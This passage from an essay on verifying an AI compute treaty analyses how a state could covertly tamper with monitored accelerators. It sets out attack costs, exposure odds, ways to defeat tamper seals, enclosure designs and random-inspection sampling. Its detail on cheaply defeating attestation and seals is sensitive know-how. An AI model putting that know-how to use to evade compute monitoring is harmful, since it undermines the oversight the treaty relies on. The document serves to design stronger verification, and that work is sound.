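In the earlier example, 100 of a site's 10,000 accelerators reach MIRI's threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 116 days. Gloria Z, who gave the example in a June 2026 post for a MIRI fellowship, rounds this to about 100 days and calls the calculation very rough. It somewhat overstates how fast the state could train, because it assumes 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per accelerator, which is about the peak speed of an H100, and training runs do not sustain the peak. At 40 per cent of that speed, the state would need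 250 accelerators to finish in 116 days, or nine and a half months with 100.

The equipment to attack the chips is cheap. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the parts for DDRop, their device for tampering with a server's memory, at $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding research and assembly. An attacker would need only one device per server, but even one per accelerator would cost $15,900 for a hundred accelerators, less than the price of a single H100 (about $25,000). According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the devices for two earlier attacks on server memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, cost between $50 and $1,000.

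The DDRop attack leaves the processor intact, and a technician can install it in minutes. A state also doesn't need to attack thousands of machines, since 13 servers hold enough accelerators. Ansari argues that physical attacks by states do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible, but that may be true only of attacks that open a chip and cut its circuits with an ion beam.

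Even an attack that destroys chips might be affordable. According to *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) study of hardware guarantees, whether such attacks scale depends on the success rate, the availability of equipment, and the time and money each modification takes. Suppose an attempt costs $5,000, works half the time and otherwise ruins a $25,000 chip. On average, each success then takes two attempts and ruins one chip, which costs $35,000 in total. A hundred successes would cost $3.5 million, which is little for a government.

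At that price, the state might prefer to cheat with unregistered chips. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that about $1.6 million of unregistered hardware, in clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, could perform more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations within two years. Once an attack on declared chips costs more than that, raising the cost further mainly pushes the state towards unregistered chips, provided it can get them.

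### Labour, secrecy and exposure

Labour adds little to the cost. If a technician spent a whole day on each server and cost $1,000 a day, labour for 13 servers would add $13,000. Inventing the attack takes much more work, and DDRop has nine authors at four institutions. But they have published the circuit diagrams, board files and firmware, so the next user pays almost none of the development cost.

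Keeping an attack secret is harder than paying for it. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats its own regulator to involve only a few trusted employees and to tamper only with as many chips as it could plausibly report lost, though they point out that Volkswagen's emissions fraud involved dozens of employees. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a covert operation and has more experience of keeping such operations secret than a company does. Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Tampering with 13 servers might take only a handful of people, though the team training the forbidden model would probably be larger.

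The technicians might not have to know about the attack. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers expect some attackers to tamper with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping. A state could have its own supplier do this, and the modified modules would arrive as ordinary parts.

Hardware failures are common in large data centres, so chips ruined in an attack might not attract attention. Rahman cites Meta's rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours while training a large model. At that rate, a site with 10,000 accelerators would have about five failures a day. Not every failure destroys a chip, but a few extra dead chips would be easy to explain unless inspectors examined each one.

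The risk of exposure depends heavily on the treaty's training limit. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals with strict limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The table applies the two formulas to a state that wants to reach each limit in 116 days, buys one DDRop device per accelerator and has eight accelerators per server.

| Treaty threshold (operations) | Accelerators needed | Cost of devices | Servers to break | Chance of exposure at 0.1% risk per server | Chance of exposure at 1% risk per server |
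|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 100 | $15,900 | 13 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,000 | $159,000 | 125 | 12% | 72% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 100,000 | $15.9 million | 12,500 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A state can afford the equipment in every row. The risk of exposure would worry it seriously at the highest threshold but only slightly at the lowest, unless the verifier can raise the risk per server well above 1 per cent.

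These figures assume that the risks are independent, which they often won't be. An inspector who finds one device will search the other servers for more, and a single informant could expose the whole operation. But if the inspectors' method cannot detect the device at all, they will miss it in all 12,500 servers.

Rahman notes that an illegal project is more likely to be detected the longer it runs, which favours short projects, but a faster project needs more hardware and leaves more to find. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes about 11,600 accelerator-days, however many accelerators the state uses. If installing the devices is the riskiest part, the state would do better to break fewer servers and use them for longer.

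### Making each machine harder to attack

DDRop and TEE.fail both work because a server's main memory sits on removable modules, which lets an attacker fit a small board between a module and its socket. Designers could instead put the memory inside the processor's package, as they already do for the fast memory of AI accelerators. Petrie and Aarne observe that signals are much harder to modify when they stay within the chip. The attacker would need a laboratory instead of a $159 device, and would risk destroying the processor. However, the owner could no longer add memory or replace a faulty module.

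A freshness check would stop DDRop in particular. The processor currently cannot detect whether data it reads from memory are the latest version, so when DDRop makes a memory module discard a write, the processor later decrypts the old contents. To prevent this, the processor could keep a counter for each block of memory, store a hash of all the counters on the chip itself, and check them at every read. This would slow the machine and take up memory, which is a serious drawback for these enclaves' large workloads.

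Checking freshness would not by itself stop TEE.fail, because the attack only reads memory. Intel describes it as building a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their contents. The dictionary works because the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Mixing the counter into the encryption would change the encrypted value at every write and make the dictionary useless.

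*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each accelerator. Each one blocks part of the chip's work unless it has recently received a signed licence. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them, and Petrie suggests placing some in parts of the package that are hard to reach. Ten thousand circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Ansari thinks the allowance of 40,000 transistors per circuit looks tight once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

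Attestation is also harder than licensing, because a chip that signs reports must hold a secret key, which a circuit that only checks licences doesn't need. An attacker who extracts the key can forge reports without touching the other circuits.

A sealed enclosure around the hardware adds work for a physical attacker, who must open and reclose it without leaving a mark. Neither the enclosure nor memory inside the package protects against a software attack, which doesn't require touching the machine. Freshness checks would probably not help against the recent software attacks on AMD processors either, because those attacks corrupt traffic inside the processor before it reaches the memory. Petrie's proposal could help a little if the circuits came in several designs, so that a single flaw would not compromise all of them.

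With a software break, the state pays the fixed cost of finding the flaw and almost nothing else. If that cost were $1 million, it would come to $10,000 per accelerator for a hundred accelerators, but only $100 per accelerator for all 10,000 at the site. The state could use the same flaw at every other site with the same processors, and it would not need to hide devices or keep technicians quiet.

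### AI and the cost of finding an attack

The fixed cost is largely skilled labour, and AI is reducing the amount needed. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months). According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a sophisticated attack of this kind can take people days or weeks to write, and researchers had already produced some in hours with older models.

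The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so they may have found more simply because they searched more. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI sees a clearer gain in the low overall rate of false alarms, which leaves people with less to check.

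All of this concerns software, and a model that writes attacks on web browsers may not help design a circuit board like DDRop's. Software attacks on enclaves fall between these two cases because they depend on firmware and undocumented chip settings. A state that owns the machines could have AI models try combinations of settings on real processors and automatically check whether the protection fails. Epoch AI's benchmarks do not measure that kind of search.

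Defenders can use the same models, and Gloria Z expects AI to speed up repairs as well as attacks. But repairs also have to reach the machines, and computer makers took weeks or months to deliver fixes for Intel's older enclaves. Epoch AI concludes that if models like Mythos became widely available, developers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. Models have improved since that assessment in June 2026, so a treaty should not rely on attacks staying expensive to find.

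### How secure is secure enough?

Petrie and Aarne think hardware guarantees are secure enough if most actors in most circumstances would lose more than they gained by breaking them. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made cheating less attractive without perfect verification. That precedent is discouraging because the convention has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

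Baker and colleagues make the task easier by aiming to catch only large-scale cheating, which they define as using thousands of advanced chips for several months. A hundred diverted accelerators would be too few to count. They suggest a limit of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical, since the leading developers already work near that scale. Verification often relies on samples and estimates, so a small violation can be hard to tell from statistical noise. Looking for small violations would also mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware.

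Under a treaty with a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, however, they are enough for a violation. The number needed will also fall as training methods improve. Rahman assumes that even under a strict treaty, software would become 50 per cent more efficient each year. At that rate, training a model that once took 100 accelerators would take about 13 after five years, which fit in two servers.

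Small diversions can also add up. Rahman finds that developers could train one model across many separate clusters linked by ordinary internet connections, with some loss of efficiency. If a state diverted 1 per cent of the computing at each of ten sites like the one in the example, it could do 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 116 days. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis that considers each route separately could miss a mix of small violations at declared and undeclared sites.

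The right level of security therefore depends on how much cheating the treaty can tolerate. Petrie's security circuits are meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. Petrie treats resistance to a state as a more ambitious goal. If a hundred chips are enough to violate a treaty, a defence that becomes too expensive to break only at 10,000 chips would not protect it.

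*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that protection against tampering may have to be unusually reliable, because secretly evading the rules could bring large economic or military advantages. It recommends several layers of defence. Ansari's standard of hardware that reveals tampering is meant for states. For companies and non-state groups, breaking the hardware only has to cost more than complying. The prices support this distinction, since $35,000 per chip might deter a company that wants to avoid a licence fee but not a government that wants a strategic advantage.

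For a state, then, deterrence depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose the harm from exposure would be ten times what the state gains by cheating. If we ignore the cost of the attack, the state is better off complying once its chance of exposure passes 10 per cent. With 13 servers to break, that requires a risk of about 0.8 per cent per server. If the harm would be only twice the gain, the chance has to pass 50 per cent, which requires a risk of about 5 per cent per server. The reports from a broken server look normal to a remote verifier, so that risk has to come from informants, evidence outside the chip, or inspectors who can tell that somebody has opened the machine.

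## Can tampering be made visible if it cannot be prevented?

An inspector can tell that somebody has opened a machine only if doing so leaves a mark that the owner cannot remove. Tamper-evident hardware is built to leave such a mark, and the simplest example is a numbered seal on a cabinet door. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, explains that seals, unlike locks, record entry but do not prevent it.

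Tamper-responding hardware goes further and destroys the secrets it holds when its sensors detect a breach. IBM sells small computers that protect cryptographic keys this way. Tamper-proof hardware would keep every attacker out, but nobody makes it. The nearest familiar equivalent is a safe, which manufacturers rate by how many minutes it resists attack.

### Seals, meshes and radio

An inspector fits a basic seal by threading a wire through a door's fastening and locking the ends inside a numbered cap. A number is easy to copy, so better seals also contain something random. The metal seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long used have random scratches inside the cap. The agency photographs these scratches beforehand and checks them against the photograph when the seal comes back.

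A fibre-optic seal replaces the wire with a loop of many thin plastic fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of them at random, so light shone into one end comes out of the other as a unique pattern of bright dots. Anyone who cuts and rejoins the loop changes the pattern. American Scientist (2006) mentions such loops on containers of nuclear material. Another method is to spread clear resin full of reflective flakes over a joint or screw and photograph it under light from several angles. A forger would have to put every flake back at the same position and tilt.

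An inspector has to visit to read these marks, but electronic methods can raise an alarm at once, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In a conductive mesh, a thin track winds through the walls of an enclosure, and a circuit measures the track's resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts the track changes the reading. A battery keeps the circuit running when the power is off.

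The walls can also act as a physical unclonable function. The chip measures the mesh's electrical properties and computes its key from them. A hole changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer produce the key or sign reports with it. This needs no battery, but computing the key can take seconds, so a fast attacker might get in before the chip detects the hole. An active sensor can respond in about a millisecond.

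Radio sensing can detect a probe pushed into a closed metal case. A transmitter inside the case sends a signal, and a receiver records its reflections off the walls and components, which change when a probe enters. However, tests of the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had used only metallic probes, so it is unclear how well it detects plastic or glass tools.

Cameras can watch a whole room, and data centres usually have them already. Harack and colleagues suggest adding infrared cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors, which could detect someone opening a server without revealing what its chips were calculating. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes linking tamper-evident cameras and door-access logs to the chips' attestation reports, so that an outsider could compare them.

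False alarms are a serious problem for any method that responds automatically. Suppose each of a site's 10,000 accelerators has its own enclosure, and each enclosure raises one false alarm every ten years. The site would have almost three false alarms a day. If each one destroyed a $25,000 chip, they would cost $25 million a year. With tamper evidence alone, a false alarm requires only an inspection.

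### How quickly people defeated seals

From about 1991, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested the seals that governments and companies relied on. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covered 79 designs without electronics, including some in use or under consideration for nuclear security. For every design, the team found a quick, low-tech way to fool an inspector. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston and Garcia, reports the same result for 94 seals, including electronic ones.

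According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the attacks on the seals took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes. In most of them, the attacker opened the seal, closed it again and repaired the damage. Expensive seals were hardly better, as each extra dollar in price added less than a second, on average, to the time needed.

At four minutes per seal, one technician could open and reseal the 13 servers from the earlier example in 52 minutes, and all 1,250 servers at the site in about 83 hours.

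These tests are decades old, and the results do not show that good seals are impossible. The study of 79 designs concluded that minor, cheap changes would greatly improve many of them. In *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, Johnston (2001) likewise thought that better seals, or better use of existing ones, could help, and noted that few seals seemed designed for disarmament. But the Los Alamos team used simple tools, and a state would have much better ones.

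Petrie and Aarne accept that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but argue that breaking seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would probably attract attention. This is much less reassuring if a violation takes 13 servers than if it takes 12,500. A seal is more useful in view of a camera, because the attacker then also needs four unobserved minutes at each server.

### Chip, server, rack or building

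Designers can put the protected boundary around a single chip, a server, a rack of servers or the whole building. Smaller boundaries mean more seals to check, while larger ones have to be opened more often for legitimate repairs because parts inside them keep failing.

The table applies Meta's rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours to the site with 10,000 accelerators. Not every failure requires a repair inside the enclosure, so the last column gives the shortest likely interval between openings.

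| Boundary | Tampering it can reveal | Tampering it can miss | Number at the site | Average time between failures inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | Probing or cutting the chip | Devices attached to the server's main memory | 10,000 | 5.7 years |
| Server with 8 accelerators | Devices inside the server, swapped parts | New cables between servers | 1,250 | 8.6 months |
| Rack with 72 accelerators | New cables between the rack's servers | Changes to the network outside the rack | 139 | 29 days |
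| Building | Equipment and people coming in | Tampering by staff who are allowed inside | 1 | 5 hours |

A seal around the accelerator forces an attacker to use advanced tools, such as an ion-beam machine, to alter the chip's circuits. But it would not reveal the DDRop or TEE.fail attacks, which use devices outside the accelerator. The seal has to cover the whole server to reveal those attacks.

Sealing a rack is easier because it depends less on the design of the accelerators. But Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, and a rack with 72 accelerators would have a failure about once a month. They suggest including spare accelerators so that the rack can keep working after a few failures. Spares suit racks whose accelerators connect through central switches, as in NVIDIA's NVL72. They are harder to use with Google's chips, which pass data to their neighbours in a grid,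 because one failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

A larger enclosure also gives an attacker more accelerators for each successful break-in. A state seeking a hundred accelerators would have to open 13 enclosures if each server is sealed separately, but only two if each rack is. If each break-in carries a 1 per cent risk of exposure, sealing racks instead of servers cuts the state's total risk from 12 per cent to 2 per cent.

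Cooling limits all these designs. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to cross the boundary, and an attacker could put a tool through the same opening. One idea is to fill the air vents with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, and to use radio to check that nobody has altered the foam. Another is to circulate liquid in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass the heat through the wall to a second loop outside.

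Guarding the building is the quickest option to set up. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. Harack and colleagues would borrow from nuclear arms control and monitor the doors and other points that people and equipment must pass through. Inspectors would be there often at first, then return for random checks and to supervise repairs and upgrades. With about five failures a day at a site this size, supervising every repair would require inspectors to be there permanently, and Harack and colleagues leave open how much it would slow the work.

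They also describe a more speculative arrangement for military computing, in which both sides inspect a small data centre inside a shipping container and then seal it. The owner can take the container anywhere without revealing its location, as long as its sensors keep sending signals. If the signals stop for longer than an agreed time, or anything needs repair, the owner has to bring the container back for inspection.

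### The FlexHEG enclosure

The most ambitious plan for enclosing AI chips is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, called for nearly tamper-proof hardware, in which even highly sophisticated tampering could not bypass the chip's checks without permanently disabling the chip.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), published the same month, describes a design that puts each accelerator in an enclosure with its memory and a small open-source computer, called the guarantee processor in later versions. All data and instructions going to or from the accelerator pass through this processor. It can check them against the treaty's rules, encrypt what leaves the enclosure, and block forbidden work.

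If the sensors detect a breach, both chips erase their secrets. That stops the owner from signing false reports with a stolen key, but the accelerator could still do undeclared work. The enclosure must therefore also destroy the accelerator before the attacker can disconnect the guarantee processor. Capacitors inside the enclosure could supply a burst of power that permanently sets thousands or millions of tiny switches throughout the chip, disabling its arithmetic circuits. Another option is to ignite nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy the chip.

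An enemy who could set off this response remotely could destroy a country's AI chips. Petrie and colleagues list resistance to such an attack among their design requirements.

The designers have become more cautious about what an enclosure can withstand. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could get into the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, though they found the cost per device hard to estimate. Ansari quotes a warning from the FlexHEG literature that "early versions may need to compromise on security" and that reaching a high physical standard could take several years.

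Existing products do not settle the question. Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers have broken an older IBM model. But the makers publish little about their defences, and the devices protect processors that produce far less heat than an AI accelerator.

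Petrie and Aarne also set a lower target than the original memo. They argue that tamper evidence is enough for verification, because a state cheating covertly wants to avoid discovery. Only enforcement requires tamper response, since a state that openly abandons the treaty no longer cares about broken seals. Their first proposed project is a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres. They think it would take two to ten person-years to adapt from known methods and could be ready within one to three years.

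Tamper evidence also works only if inspectors examine the hardware before the violation does harm. A state using 100 accelerators needs 116 days to reach the strict threshold, which leaves time for an inspection. If it uses all 10,000, it needs about 28 hours, so inspectors would probably find the broken seals only after the model was finished.

### Is evidence enough, or must somebody watch?

Ansari's standard for states, tamper evidence, requires only that an attack on the chips leave traces. Inspectors might find these traces by examining the hardware, cutting sample chips open to look at their layers, or noticing inconsistencies in the register of chips.

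In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya is less willing to rely on traces. Nobody knows everything a leading state can do, so Cankaya thinks full assurance against tampering is unlikely soon, if ever. The draft would use seals and hardware keys only as extra layers. Cameras, sensors or guards from diverse backgrounds would watch the machines whenever they were in use.

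Under this plan, the verifier would continuously monitor the outside of the building, everyone who entered it and every device they handled. Sensors would listen for suspicious radio signals and sounds from the servers and send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would check any seals on a random sample of machines.

The disagreement is over whether traces of tampering last until an inspector arrives. The Los Alamos results support Cankaya, since most of the attacks on seals included repairing the damage. Cankaya also points out that a state could practise on copies of the monitored equipment until it could remove every trace. Cameras and guards can catch tampering even if it leaves no trace. Ansari's standard is cheaper, though, and may be enough where a violation requires tampering with thousands of machines, because one bad repair would expose it. The standard seems unlikely to work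 alone where 13 servers are enough for a violation.

Neither approach helps if somebody tampered with the hardware before the monitoring began. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers states that hide devices inside servers where they expect even a trained inspector to miss them. Changes made in the chip factory can be even harder to find. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes an attack that alters only the dopants, the trace elements added to the silicon. This leaves the circuit's layout unchanged and is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

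If a chip were altered before it was sealed, the seal would keep everyone, including the inspectors, from examining it. Harack and colleagues propose a shared facility where engineers from both sides could examine equipment before it goes into use. Neither side could alter the equipment in private after the other had approved it. The engineers could find a modified memory module or a hidden device, but they would probably miss a well-made change inside an advanced chip.

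### Software attacks, boot records and logs

The recent software attacks on AMD's processors would leave even a perfect seal intact, because they don't require opening the server. Seals are more useful against TEE.fail, which involves opening it, because a broken seal would show that someone had been inside even after the owner had removed the equipment used in the attack.

The closest software equivalent to a seal is the boot record, the set of hashes that a machine logs as it starts. If the verifier keeps every record, it can see when the machine restarted, which might reveal an unexplained restart in the middle of a declared training run.

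Besides secure boot, some chips have rollback protection, which rejects firmware older than a version number held in secure memory. Effective rollback protection would have stopped owners of Milan servers from returning to the old firmware that the seed extraction needs, but it does not protect against a flaw in the current version.

A boot record covers only start-up, so it would stay accurate even if an attack such as Staleus later altered the running software. An owner who can forge the chip's reports can forge the boot record too, because the same chip signs both.

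The verifier might learn more from a record kept by another device. Fabricked and Mior need control of the server's start-up firmware, so a separate chip that recorded this firmware could reveal a modified version. BreakFAST and Staleus need only the hypervisor, which the owner can change while the machine is running.

Logs of the machine's work have a similar weakness, but the verifier can protect the older entries. Suppose the machine sends the verifier a hash of its log every minute, and each hash also covers the previous one. An owner who breaks the machine on Tuesday can falsify the log from then on, but cannot change Monday's entries unnoticed, because the verifier already holds their hashes.

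A gap in the log is a reason to inspect the machine, but it is weak evidence of cheating. Petrie and Aarne suggest having each accelerator send a regular signal that all is well, and investigating any that miss one. Harack and colleagues caution that AI chips often need maintenance or fail completely, so a lost connection is not reliable evidence of tampering.

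## How many machines must inspectors check at random?

A broken seal is useful only if an inspector sees it, and inspectors cannot open all 1,250 servers at a site on every visit. They can open a random sample instead. The state then cannot know which servers are safe to alter, and the inspectors can calculate their chance of finding at least one altered server, which would be enough to justify searching the rest.

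*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed checks of this kind for AI chips. The proposal treats the prover as a covert adversary, which will cheat only if it expects to stay undetected. Inspectors therefore don't need to be certain of catching it, only likely enough to deter it.

### The chance of finding one altered machine

Suppose a site has N machines, the state has altered m of them, and inspectors draw n. The first altered machine escapes the draw with probability (N − n)/N. If it escapes, the inspectors' n machines all come from the other N − 1, so the second altered machine escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance of missing all of them is the product of m such fractions:

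(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

The chance of finding at least one is 1 minus this product.

The fractions are nearly equal, so replacing each with the middle one, 1 − n/(N − (m − 1)/2), barely changes the result. Let b be the accepted chance of missing every altered machine. Setting the product equal to b and solving for n gives

n = (N − (m − 1)/2) × (1 − b<sup>1/m</sup>)

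In the running example, a state needs 100 of the site's 10,000 accelerators to exceed the strict treaty threshold in 116 days. If it has altered those accelerators themselves, inspectors must check about 294 at random to have a 95 per cent chance (b = 0.05) of finding at least one of them.

The cheap physical attacks alter the server instead, and 13 servers hold enough accelerators. With N = 1,250 servers and m = 13 altered ones, inspectors have to open about 256 servers, a fifth of the site. Picking individual accelerators at random would not save much work, since 294 accelerators would be spread over about 265 servers.

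| What inspectors draw from | Machines on the list | Altered machines | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at one site | 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| Servers at one site | 1,250 | 13 | 256 |
| Servers at one site, threshold ten times higher | 1,250 | 125 | 28 |
| Servers at ten such sites | 12,500 | 13 | 2,570 |
| Servers at ten such sites, threshold ten times higher | 12,500 | 125 | 295 |

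The treaty's threshold affects the workload more than anything else the negotiators control. Raising it tenfold cuts the sample at one site from 256 servers to 28. Adding sites increases the workload, because the state can put its 13 altered servers in any of them, so inspectors have to open a fifth of the servers at every site.

The IAEA plans its checks on containers of nuclear material in the same way. Its m is the number of containers a state would have to tamper with to obtain a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one nuclear weapon. The agency uses a slightly simpler formula, N × (1 − b<sup>1/m</sup>), rounded up, which gives 258 for the 13 servers. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation never reduces the agency's sample by more than three items.

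### Repeated visits and missed devices

Opening 256 servers at once would disrupt the site, so suppose inspectors open 50 each month instead. Each visit has about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 13 altered servers. A training run that takes 116 days leaves time for three visits, which together have about an 80 per cent chance. Raising the chance above 95 per cent would take six visits.

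Inspectors must draw from all the servers each time, including those they have already opened, or the state could alter those without risk of being caught. The checks also work only if the state leaves its devices in place between visits or leaves marks when it removes them.

A state that alters every server needs only about 28 hours to pass the threshold, so monthly visits would still come too late to stop it.

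Inspectors may also open an altered server and notice nothing. If they recognise only half of the altered servers they open, a sample of 256 gives about a 76 per cent chance of detection instead of 95. To get back to 95 per cent, they would have to open about 514 servers, or two-fifths of the site.

That calculation assumes that each miss happens independently and by chance. A larger sample does not help against a software attack or a device that the examination cannot detect.

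### A complete list and a fair draw

Inspectors cannot select a machine that is missing from their list. Shavit would compile the list from a directory of chip owners that begins at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with a 14-nanometre process or finer, so monitors could count the chips these plants made and follow each one to its buyer. Inspections would then test the directory. If an owner cannot show inspectors the chip with the requested serial number, the owner may have sold it or moved it to a secret site.

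The owner might also borrow a clean machine from another site. In the nuclear equivalent, a state moves the same material between facilities so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA guards against this by inspecting the facilities at the same time or within a short period.

Neither side should be able to steer the draw. A prover that could steer it would protect its altered servers, while a verifier might choose the servers with the most valuable secrets. They can prevent both with a commit-and-reveal coin toss:

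1. The prover hands over a list that numbers its servers from 1 to 1,250, so that it cannot renumber them later.
2. The verifier secretly picks a number, say 803, adds a long random string, and gives the prover a hash of the two together.
3. The prover picks a number, say 611, and announces it.
4. The verifier reveals 803 and the random string, and the prover checks them against the hash.
5. Both sides add the two numbers, subtracting 1,250 if the total is higher than that. The result here is 164, so inspectors open server 164.

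If either side picks its number at random, every server is equally likely to be chosen. The hash prevents the verifier from changing its number after hearing the prover's, and the random string keeps the prover from finding the verifier's number by hashing all 1,250 possibilities. To draw 256 servers, the two sides would use much longer numbers and feed the total into a published program that shuffles the list of servers.

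The verifier should commit first. It then knows which servers were chosen as soon as the prover announces its number, but the prover has to wait for the reveal, which can take place inside the server hall. If the prover committed first, it would learn this before the inspectors and could stall while technicians cleaned up the chosen servers. The verifier could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the result, so the treaty should make it forfeit the visit for refusing.

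### How much warning to give

A secret draw does not help if the state has time to restore every altered server before the inspectors arrive. If removing a memory device took ten minutes, one technician could restore 13 servers in just over two hours.

Ordinary nuclear inspections allow much more time than that. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state gets at least 24 hours' notice for facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice for others. The agency may make some routine visits without notice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that AI inspections also often come at short notice and at random times.

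Seals make short notice less important, but a state that can restore them needs only a few more minutes per server, so inspectors should still give as little notice as the host will accept.

At plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA also has operators send their operating data to a "mailbox" in near real time. Inspectors arrive on random dates to compare the data with what is in the plant, so operators have to commit to their figures before they know whether anyone will check them. Data centres could do the same with hashes of their workload records.

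### What inspectors would examine

In Shavit's scheme, the inspector confirms each chip's serial number, collects its activity log, and checks the parts that produce the log for physical tampering. To detect the recent memory attacks, the inspector would also have to remove the server's memory modules, look for a board between each module and its socket, and compare the wiring with photographs of an approved server.

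Inspectors can check many servers quickly and study a few parts more slowly. The IAEA takes a similar approach to nuclear material. According to Nuclear Engineering International, radiation measurements that leave an item intact are accurate to within 1 to 10 per cent, while laboratory analysis of samples from a few items is accurate to within 0.1 to 1 per cent.

The equivalent for a chip is to strip it layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping several copies of a chip to different depths at once, or by scanning only the security circuits. The first method destroys more chips, and with either method the verifier must still check that the photographs match an honest design.

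Destructive tests are better at catching a change to a whole batch than a change to a few chips. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100 altered accelerator chips in a stock of 10,000, inspectors would have to destroy 294 chips, at a cost of more than $7 million. A sample of five gives the same chance only if about 45 per cent of the chips are altered. A change to the design at the factory might affect that many chips, but technicians tampering with them one at a time would not.

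Even then, the microscope may not reveal the change. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied electron-microscope images of four chips made with 90- to 28-nanometre processes. In every chip, they found pairs of standard building blocks that looked the same but did different things, usually because one gave the opposite output of the other.

They designed a back door for a small open-source processor by swapping such blocks. It would give an attacker extra privileges and would not show up in images of this kind. Lookalike pairs were most common in the 28-nanometre chip, and AI accelerators use much finer processes. The result applies only to these images, though, and more expensive microscopy might reveal differences between some of the pairs. Chip designers can also make later inspections more reliable by avoiding blocks that have a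 lookalike.

Ansari considers physical inspection usable now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. The survey also cites Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. They judge that the top level, which includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples and monitoring meant to catch active deception, is not yet feasible. Opening servers to look for parts that don't belong there is thus a realistic first step, but proving that the chips themselves are trustworthy is much further off.

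### Protecting the host's secrets

An inspector who opens a server to check for tampering might also find model weights or military data. The layout of the hall may show how a company trains its models.

Shavit suggests removing storage drives and taking the selected servers to a neutral site, so that foreign inspectors never enter the data centre. This protects the host, but someone the verifier trusts must stay with the servers on the way, or the prover could swap them. Switching a server off also clears the weights from its working memory, but it clears any evidence that the owner had altered the running program too.

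Nuclear inspectors already work under such restrictions. At some uranium enrichment plants, they can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice under rules that protect the technology. They may look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. A state may also ask for "managed access" to protect commercial or other sensitive information, as long as inspectors can still do enough to give credible assurance. An AI treaty could similarly let the host cover screens and labels but not the memory sockets.

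### Shavit's proposal and its successors

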